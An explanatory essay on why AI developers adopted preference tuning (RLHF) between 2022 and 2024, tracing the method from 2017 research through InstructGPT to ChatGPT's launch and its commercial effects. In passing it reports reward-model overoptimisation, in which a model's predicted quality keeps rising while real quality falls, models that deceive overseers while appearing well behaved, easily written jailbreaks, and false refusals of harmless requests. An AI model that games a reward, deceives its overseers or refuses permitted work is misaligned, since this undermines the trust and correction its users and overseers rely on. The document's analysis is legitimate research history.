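# ChatGPT's launch and why AI companies adopted preference tuning, 2022 to 2024

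## What preference tuning is and what would reveal a company's motive

Preference tuning is a method of training a language model on human judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released on 30 November 2022, and by the end of 2024 almost every chatbot developer used preference tuning in some form. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that many companies at first doubted they needed RLHF. By his account, preference tuning became necessary for a good model in late 2023.

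Several of the researchers who developed preference tuning for language models did so because they were concerned about AI safety. They wanted practice at making AI systems do what people intend before those systems became powerful enough for mistakes to be dangerous. The companies that adopted the method later may have shared that concern, or they may just have seen ChatGPT succeed and wanted a chatbot as good.

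Companies' motive for adopting preference tuning bears on whether they will adopt safety methods that have not yet spread. Some of these methods would make a model easier to monitor or correct but no more pleasant to use. If companies adopted preference tuning because it sold, its spread is little evidence of whether they will pay for such methods. If they adopted it out of concern for safety, the industry has at least one precedent for adopting a costly technique for the sake of safety.

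### From base model to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, gambling legislation and the 2009 calendar. Given the same words, the assistant Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

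Preference tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of this method. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

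In preference tuning, people judge answers instead of writing them. In RLHF, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human choices for training runs in which the model wrote two million samples. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the annotators. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.

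The scores acquire their meaning from a formula that links them to the annotators' choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

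During training, the developer compares each prediction with the annotator's choice and adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B, which leads to a larger adjustment. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect what annotators tend to like, although they cannot do so perfectly, partly because people differ. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of the comparisons they checked.

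The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of SFT:

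reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

The constant β sets how strict the penalty is. If an answer scores 1.2 and the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the final score is about 0.9.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, optimised with increasing strength against the same reward model, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved them. With more, quality fell while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, so its answers stay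 similar to those the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the language model from settling on one kind of answer.

Preference tuning pushes a model in whatever direction the annotators' judgements and the code set, as an accident at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and had told annotators to mark down sexually explicit text heavily. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The run continued while the researchers slept, and they woke to a model that produced explicit text from any opening. Instructions to annotators are therefore unusually good evidence of a company's motive, since they record what the company wanted the model to become.

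### Where the method came from

The modern version dates from 2017, when researchers mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed the better behaviour. They could train a system to play Atari games without access to the game score, using feedback on less than 1% of its activity. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. They gave two reasons for the work: the wish to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and the worry, then shared by a small group of researchers, that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from what people value.

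Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It worked for style with very little data. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. It worked less well for summarising, where the model learned from 60,000 judgements mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators chose its summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a warning. They suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text because it was a fast way to confirm accuracy.

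A year later Stiennon and colleagues fixed much of this by training their annotators closely and collecting comparisons in large batches. People preferred the summaries from their tuned model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the human-written originals 61% of the time. An SFT model ten times larger managed 43%. The result had obvious commercial relevance, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. But the work was expensive. The larger of their two models took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, and the data took thousands of hours of annotators' time.

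Both papers give safety as one reason among others. Ziegler and colleagues call the work important for both capability and safety. For capability, they single out dialogue, where it is hard to define the goal without a human taking part. Stiennon and colleagues say longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". Researchers had therefore publicly linked this work to both safety and capability more than two years before ChatGPT.

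Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 team, gave a fuller account in a January 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He says he had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble once people could no longer evaluate what AI systems did, and he was mainly interested in remedies, such as using AI assistants to help the human judges. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper problem. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection and get others working on the remedies.

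He also argues more generally that harder problems are difficult to study before someone has built the basic solution, and that people learn more about how the approach fails from a working system than from argument. He adds that the more ambitious proposals need the same technical parts, above all a reward learned from an expensive human overseer.

Christiano wrote this two months after ChatGPT's launch, in response to people in the safety community who thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened its dangers. He therefore had strong reason to emphasize the safety motive, but the 2017 paper supports his account. It mentions the concern about misalignment, and its system, which learned to play Atari games from human feedback, was not a product anyone could sell. In a comment under the post, he says the team did the work "before it was a big deal commercially".

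In the same comment, Christiano, who helped develop RLHF for safety reasons, said he thought others would have adopted it eventually, once it mattered commercially. By his account, safety and commercial motives had begun to overlap inside OpenAI too. The 2020 work refined the method until it looked ready for production, and some of the team then moved on to applying it there, which led to InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as a technique that makes language models easier to use and more effective. This description covers what the method does but doesn't explain why any particular company chose it.

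### Four motives

A company might adopt preference tuning for one or more of four reasons. The product motive is to make a chatbot that people will use and pay for. The brand-safety motive is to avoid offensive or embarrassing output that would hurt the company. The compliance motive is to satisfy a law, a regulator or a public pledge. The catastrophic-risk motive is to learn how to keep much more capable AI systems under human direction.

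Brand safety causes the most confusion, because companies tend to call it simply "safety". It does protect people to some degree, since it spares some users abuse. But the company acts to avoid its own losses, such as bad press, departing customers and a fall in the share price, so it has reason to spend only up to roughly what a scandal would cost. That makes brand safety a commercial motive, closer to product quality than to the concerns Christiano describes. Commenters under his post reasoned in these terms. One argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they tended to say controversial things, and that RLHF gave finer control over this than SFT could. Another thought that the two methods differ modestly in producing good answers and more in preventing bad ones, and that preventing bad answers decides whether a company dares to release a product.

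Christiano writes that RLHF can produce a model that does nothing that looks bad, but that some things look fine and are actually bad. This distinction helps to separate the motives. A company worried about its reputation can stop once its model does nothing that looks bad. Someone worried about catastrophe is mainly concerned with behavior that looks fine but is bad, since an AI system that deceives its overseers will look well behaved. Stiennon and colleagues raised this problem at the end of their paper, saying they particularly wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output. Brand safety does not easily explain spending money on that problem.

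### What each motive predicts

The table shows how a company would be expected to behave under each motive in its pure form, using five things that outsiders can sometimes observe. These expectations are inferences from the definitions, and a real company will rarely match one column throughout. Developers usually ask annotators to judge answers on helpfulness, which means doing what the user wants, and harmlessness, which means avoiding harm.

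| What to look at | Product | Brand safety | Compliance | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the pipeline starts | When a chatbot nears release, or after a rival's success | Just before a public release, or after an embarrassment | After a rule or pledge appears, with a deadline in view | Before there is a product, on models too weak to sell |
| What annotators judge first | Helpfulness, style, ease of use | Offensive or newsworthy output | The categories that the rule names | Honesty, and tasks whose results people find hard to check |
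| How data divides between helpfulness and harmlessness | Mostly helpfulness | A sizeable harmlessness share, aimed at what the public will see | Enough harmlessness data to pass inspection | A large harmlessness share even where no customer or regulator asks for it |
| What happens when the two conflict | The company cuts refusals that annoy users | It accepts clumsy refusals on controversial subjects | It refuses what the rule forbids and answers the rest | It accepts a weaker or later product |
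| What people say privately and publicly | Users and revenue in private, perhaps safety in public | Press and reputation in private, "responsibility" in public | Legal duties in both | The same concern in both, dating from before the money |

Timing is the easiest of these to establish, because papers and releases carry dates. A company that built a preference-tuning pipeline in 2021 was not copying ChatGPT, but a later start is harder to interpret. ChatGPT's launch demonstrated a market, showed that the method worked on a general-purpose assistant, and drew the attention of regulators and the press. A company that began in early 2023 could have been responding to any of these. Lambert recalls that "Instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase at the time, meaning that SFT would do. Data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million also put RLHF out of reach for many groups that published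 their models openly. A company that still paid for preference tuning must have expected it to do something that SFT would not.

What a company could reasonably have expected from preference tuning depends on how much it improves a product. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, another member of the forum, disagreed about this at length. If SFT produces a chatbot nearly as good, a company that also pays for RLHF probably has some further reason, which may be brand safety or a longer-term concern. If the difference is large, the product motive is enough to explain the choice, and adoption alone is almost no evidence of other motives.

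The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is the better test of a company's motive, because the company has to give something up. If a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, a model with heavy harmlessness training may refuse because of the word "kill". Every developer has a reason to remove such false refusals, or refusals of harmless requests, whatever its motive. A company's choices reveal more after the easy fixes, when reducing false refusals means more harmful answers, or when more testing means a later launch. Even then, a sacrifice is weak evidence of concern about harm if it also protects the company's future revenue, as when a firm withholds a chatbot for fear of ridicule.

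Annotation data must be interpreted with similar care. An instruction against offensive content doesn't necessarily reflect a concern for brand safety, since Ziegler and colleagues gave annotators such an instruction in 2019 for a research model with no customers. A large share of helpfulness data doesn't rule out the catastrophic-risk motive either, because someone who wants to study how human feedback fails on hard tasks needs a model that can attempt them.

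### How far such evidence reaches

A company's motive is hard to identify mainly because the same pipeline serves all four motives. The annotators, reward model and training code are the same whether the company wants sales or wants to learn about controlling future systems, and a single comparison can reward an answer for being both useful and inoffensive. Stiennon and colleagues described their techniques as generic and warned that someone could use them to make a model more persuasive or manipulative. People within a company also want different things. Researchers may join to work on catastrophic risk while the executives who approve their budget have a product in mind, and both groups can be sincere. Asking which motive would have been enough by itself is then more useful than asking which was the real one.

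Memory is another problem, because everyone who now explains why a company adopted preference tuning knows how ChatGPT turned out. Christiano was recalling decisions up to six years old during an argument about whether they had done harm. Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote because readers had interpreted it so differently. Lambert's judgement that the companies that embraced RLHF early ended up winning comes from 2026. It makes early adoption look more far-sighted than it may have seemed in 2022, when nobody knew how large an audience a chatbot would find. Documents from before the launch deserve more weight than later recollections, even when the recollections are more detailed.

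Companies also tailor what they say to their audience. Investors want to hear about growth, regulators about responsibility, and job candidates from the safety community about how seriously the company takes catastrophic risk. These statements may be true, but the company would have made them whatever its motive, so each is only weak evidence of that motive. A statement is stronger evidence when the audience is likely to dislike it, as when an executive tells investors that a launch will wait, or a safety researcher concedes that the work made the product better.

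## OpenAI: from InstructGPT to the launch of ChatGPT

From 2020, well before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold software developers access to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, through an API (an interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive text back). GPT-3 could do much of what these customers wanted, but often only with careful prompting. In January 2022 OpenAI offered them InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and in March it published the method.

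In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) present InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, as part of a longer programme of research on aligning AI with human intentions. They point out that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, but admit that work on current models does not confront the problems that only superhuman systems would raise. Concern about much more capable AI was therefore part of the stated motive from the start. The paper also describes in unusual detail what OpenAI asked its annotators to do.

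### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for their sensitivity to offensive material. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on the flagging and ranking tasks.

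For the first stage, SFT, OpenAI used contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which contractors had also written. It then trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and needed no human answers or rankings.

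Earlier projects had mostly asked annotators to choose between answers. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced far more data for the effort. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, not counting ties. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted: it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

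Reinforcement learning then raised the scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In early runs the model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by adding a term to the penalised score that the training maximised:

objective = penalised score + γ × log(probability of ordinary text under the new model).

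The last term rewards the model for still predicting the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on, and γ sets the term's weight. Adding this term removed most of the losses in performance, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

Ouyang and colleagues worry that a high alignment tax would encourage developers to leave future systems unaligned. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they write. The alignment team evidently did not expect other developers to accept a worse model for the sake of safety, so it wanted a method that companies would use anyway. The later commercial adoption of RLHF is therefore compatible with its designers having had a safety motive.

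### What the tuning improved

In the best-known result, annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that two researchers had competed to write. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size trained with SFT alone. Annotators who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the annotators who trained it.

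InstructGPT took little computing to train compared with GPT-3. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second kept up for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which is less than 2% of the GPT-3 figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, an argument that an executive could have accepted without any interest in AI safety.

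InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

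The results on toxicity were much weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained with SFT alone was the least toxic, but annotators also liked its continuations least. InstructGPT showed no improvement on tests for social bias. The tuning had mainly made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, and Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

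### What annotators put first

This obedience followed from the instructions for producing training data, which told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Annotators were still to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

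It is odd that OpenAI trained the model on one order of priorities and graded it on another. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have required design decisions that they left for later. Whether a text is harmful depends on its use, and a developer may, for example, want toxic text to train a toxicity filter. The researchers also worried that the model would refuse harmless requests. Harm also seldom came up in the data, since only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content.

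An alignment researcher could defend this order, because the first thing to establish is whether training can make a model do what people intend. But a company trying to please its customers would have chosen it too, and OpenAI collected the prompts from its customers and sold them the resulting model. The product motive and the catastrophic-risk motive called for much the same data on this project, so it is impossible to tell from the data which mattered more to OpenAI. The data are evidence against brand safety as the main reason, since a company mainly worried about embarrassment would be unlikely to train a model to comply with harmful requests.

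### The launch post

ChatGPT came out eight months after the InstructGPT paper. In the post that announced it, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built with the same methods and slightly different data. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a message at random, generated alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times. The post gives no figures for trainers, conversations, comparisons or computing power.

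OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and made it free, saying it wanted to collect users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It asked users to report bad answers, especially harmful output that turned up in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It also presented the launch as the latest step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems in stages and applying the lessons of each to the next. OpenAI did not mention competitors or revenue in the post.

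OpenAI said that ChatGPT could reject inappropriate requests, a new feature that it had deliberately left out of InstructGPT's training. It also claimed progress on the problem of models accepting false premises. The InstructGPT paper had illustrated this problem with a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, to which the model offered several theories. When asked about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

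OpenAI moved towards refusals as its audience widened from developers to the general public. Concern about its reputation could explain the timing, but the alignment team had said in March that it planned to explore refusals, so reputation need not have been the reason. OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". The InstructGPT results support the claim about untruthful outputs better than the one about harmful outputs, and the post contains no measurements of ChatGPT itself.

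In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It would also sometimes follow harmful instructions. OpenAI had added a separate filter to catch some of these, but expected it to miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content.

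### Why OpenAI launched in November 2022

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave *Fortune* one explanation for it. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began building the chatbot in early 2022 because conversation supplies the constant feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Early testers were unenthusiastic because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked suitable data. It then released the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and Brockman says he was among those who doubted it would work. OpenAI was raising money at the time, but told Kahn the timing was a coincidence.

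Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, for an investigation published in June 2026, that OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 of a rival chatbot at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, and ChatGPT was public about two weeks later. OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but had held it back, by its own account to do safety research.

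These accounts are compatible, though neither is ideal evidence. Brockman's explains why OpenAI had a finished chatbot that it wasn't using, and the Reuters report explains why it decided to launch it that month. Brockman was speaking for OpenAI just after ChatGPT had succeeded, when saying that the company had expected little did it no harm. The Reuters sources were anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to sell shares to the public. Still, four people agree on the sequence, which is considerable support. If they are right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT several months earlier because it feared a competitor. That fear cannot explain why OpenAI had a preference-tuning pipeline, which existed before the rumour.

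OpenAI's staff had modest expectations for ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

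OpenAI's employees did not foresee a mass market, so the company cannot have developed preference tuning to win one. It did have a smaller commercial reason, which was to make its models easier for developers to use, and this was probably enough to justify the modest cost of InstructGPT.

### How many people used it

Popular accounts of ChatGPT's growth mix OpenAI's own counts with outside estimates. Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached one million users in five days. The more famous figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 is an estimate by the investment bank UBS. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, and put the January average at about 13 million visitors a day, more than double the December level.

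UBS also estimated 57 million users at the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS calculated that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) reports 123 million from a UBS note of the same period, calling them "unique visitors" in one line and "active users" in another. These measures differ because one person can visit from several devices. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but it was clear in early 2023 that demand was enormous.

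ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a TechCrunch report cited in IBKR Campus' *ChatGPT's One-Year Anniversary* (2023). Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use. By 2025, OpenAI's own count was 700 million weekly users, as reported in *How people are using ChatGPT*.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used software to classify a sample of conversations. They found that nearly 80% concerned practical guidance, seeking information or writing, while programming and self-expression made up relatively small shares. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which alone holds the data, and habits in 2025 may differ from those of the first users. Even so, the findings describe a public that wants useful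 answers to everyday questions. Helpfulness training serves that demand, which also gives a company a commercial reason to care about truthfulness, since people can't rely on guidance that is wrong.

### What the launch was worth

OpenAI was losing a lot of money before it launched ChatGPT. According to documents that Kahn saw, it projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against about $545 million in costs for computing, staff and other operations. ChatGPT at first increased the losses, because OpenAI paid a few cents in computing for every free conversation.

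In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which Kahn puts at up to $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion before ChatGPT's launch. Under the terms Kahn describes, once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back $13 billion in total, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. ITIF noted that by mid-February OpenAI was testing ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription.

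The documents forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024. In October 2023 *The Information* reported, in an article that IBKR Campus lists, that Altman had told staff revenue was running at an annual rate of $1.3 billion. That rate was already above the forecast for 2024, and at about $108 million a month, two months of revenue would have exceeded the forecast for all of 2023. An annual rate multiplies a recent month or so by a full year and is not the same as revenue received, but the growth from under $30 million in 2022 is far too large for the difference to matter here.

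Investors put more than $21 billion into generative AI start-ups in the first nine months of 2023, up from just over $5 billion in all of 2022, according to PitchBook data in Financial Advisor's *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything*. Other companies that wanted some of this money had a reason to show investors a chatbot as good as OpenAI's.

### What rivals could learn, and when

Competitors learned little about how to do preference tuning from ChatGPT's launch, because the InstructGPT paper had already explained most of it in March 2022. The paper gave the size of each dataset, the formulas, the training settings, the screening test for annotators and long extracts from their instructions. Competitors did not have GPT-3 itself, the customers' prompts or the rankings, but a large company could use its own model and pay for new prompts and rankings. The paper made clear that this would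 cost a small fraction of what a large base model costs.

Before November 2022, a company could reasonably think that preference tuning was a refinement for developers who found GPT-3 awkward. ChatGPT's launch that month showed that the public would use a tuned chatbot in huge numbers, though nobody could yet say how much of the appeal came from the tuning. A year later, *ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023) described an "arms race" among large technology companies to produce competing chatbots.

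The timing offers a rough test of whether concern about safety was enough to spread preference tuning. InstructGPT's training method and the safety case for it were public for most of 2022, but proof of a mass market came only with ChatGPT's launch at the end of the year. If concern about safety had been enough, other companies should have begun adopting the method after InstructGPT.

Few other developers adopted preference tuning for a general assistant in the ten months between the releases of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The clear examples are Anthropic, which published its work in April 2022, and DeepMind, which described a chatbot called Sparrow in September. Both had research groups devoted to AI safety, and neither had put its assistant on general release. In the ten months after ChatGPT's release, to the end of September 2023, at least six more developers used human feedback to train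 their assistants: Google for Bard, Meta for Llama 2, Baidu, Alibaba and Baichuan in China, and the volunteers of the OpenAssistant project. Anthropic also began selling Claude during this period.

This comparison has weaknesses. It uses publication and release dates, but some companies may have started work privately before ChatGPT appeared. A pipeline takes months to build, so a few of the later projects could be delayed responses to InstructGPT. Smaller groups also needed a good base model to tune, and many got one only in February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama to researchers. These reasons make Christiano's view that others would have adopted RLHF eventually plausible. But they don't easily explain why Google and Meta, which were rich and had their own large models throughout 2022, released preference-tuned chatbots publicly only after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted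 one.

The dates alone also can't show how much the market influenced companies and how much pressure from regulators and the press did. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers faced different mixes of these influences and had different histories with chatbots before November 2022.

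## How much of ChatGPT's success came from preference tuning

Demand for ChatGPT was a good reason to pay for preference tuning only if the tuning was a large part of what people liked. OpenAI had changed several things since it released GPT-3 in 2020, and any of them could explain why ChatGPT attracted so many more people than the earlier models.

One possible reason for ChatGPT's success is a stronger underlying model. OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3 that would probably have been more capable than its predecessor after any kind of post-training. OpenAI also used RLHF and added conversations to the training data, so users could ask follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings. It offered the chatbot free to anyone in a chat window, whereas it had aimed its earlier models at developers. Of these changes, a rival would need the most money and time to copy the new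 base model and almost none to copy the chat window.

### What the makers said

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in *MIT Technology Review* in March, is an interview with four people who helped build ChatGPT. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw ability was not substantially different from that of earlier models on standard benchmarks. He thought it was more accessible and usable because it more readily inferred what people meant and let them get what they wanted by going back and forth. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the team had used much the same method as for InstructGPT but had added some conversational data, which turned out to have a big positive effect.

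These remarks are evidence that the stronger model was not the immediate cause of ChatGPT's success, since developers had used GPT-3.5 for months without a comparable public reaction. They don't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of RLHF. OpenAI used conversations in both SFT and RLHF, and Fedus did not say which had helped. Leike grouped the dialogue, the chat interface and the model's efforts to be helpful together as ways OpenAI had made the system "more aligned with what humans want".

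Heaven calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but that is his own description, and none of the four quantified its contribution. Leike said that OpenAI did not understand what was driving the chatbot's popularity. His team had developed RLHF, so he had reason to credit it with the success, which makes his uncertainty more persuasive than a confident answer would have been.

In the interview, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the model had learned to refuse many requests simply through training on human preferences. It also learned to introduce itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. Leike said nobody had written this phrase into the system, but the people ranking the answers liked it. Agarwal said many of the worst outputs after launch came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's training. She conceded that these were quite easy to write. Still,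 people who used ChatGPT normally were much less likely to see it behave badly than people who were trying to make it do so.

### What OpenAI had been selling

Leike's point about the API can be used to argue that RLHF did not cause ChatGPT's success. If models trained with RLHF had been on sale for almost a year and the public had ignored them, then RLHF cannot explain the success, and the chat window probably can. This argument depends on whether the models OpenAI had been selling were trained with RLHF.

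*OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's documentation, includes two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It describes their capabilities as similar, but says OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning "instead of reinforcement learning". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an index OpenAI published for researchers, which lists the training method as FeedME for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003. The post corrected an earlier belief, held even by people who studied these models closely, that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

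In FeedME, people rate the model's answers on a scale up to 7, and the developer trains the model to imitate the answers that scored 7, along with examples that people wrote. The model learns nothing from lower-scoring answers, whereas in RLHF the answers people liked less also help train the reward model. FeedME therefore falls between ordinary SFT and preference tuning, because people's ratings determine which of its own answers the model learns from, but the training itself is imitation.

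OpenAI's index also lists text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-following model, under FeedME. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, an RLHF version of GPT-3.5, only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public had little time to notice it. Developers who used OpenAI's instruction-following models during most of 2022 therefore seem to have been using supervised models, although the InstructGPT paper is best known for RLHF.

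The same documents also support the opposing view, because they show that OpenAI had a working RLHF pipeline by early 2022 and still sold models trained with FeedME. OpenAI presumably thought these models were good enough for developers, or that RLHF did not yet improve them enough to justify the trouble of running it on a commercial model.

The table shows what changed at each step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

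| Step | Underlying model | Post-training | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | None to FeedME | API for both |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 for both | FeedME to RLHF | API for both |
| text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 for both | RLHF for both, with conversations added for ChatGPT | API to free chat window |

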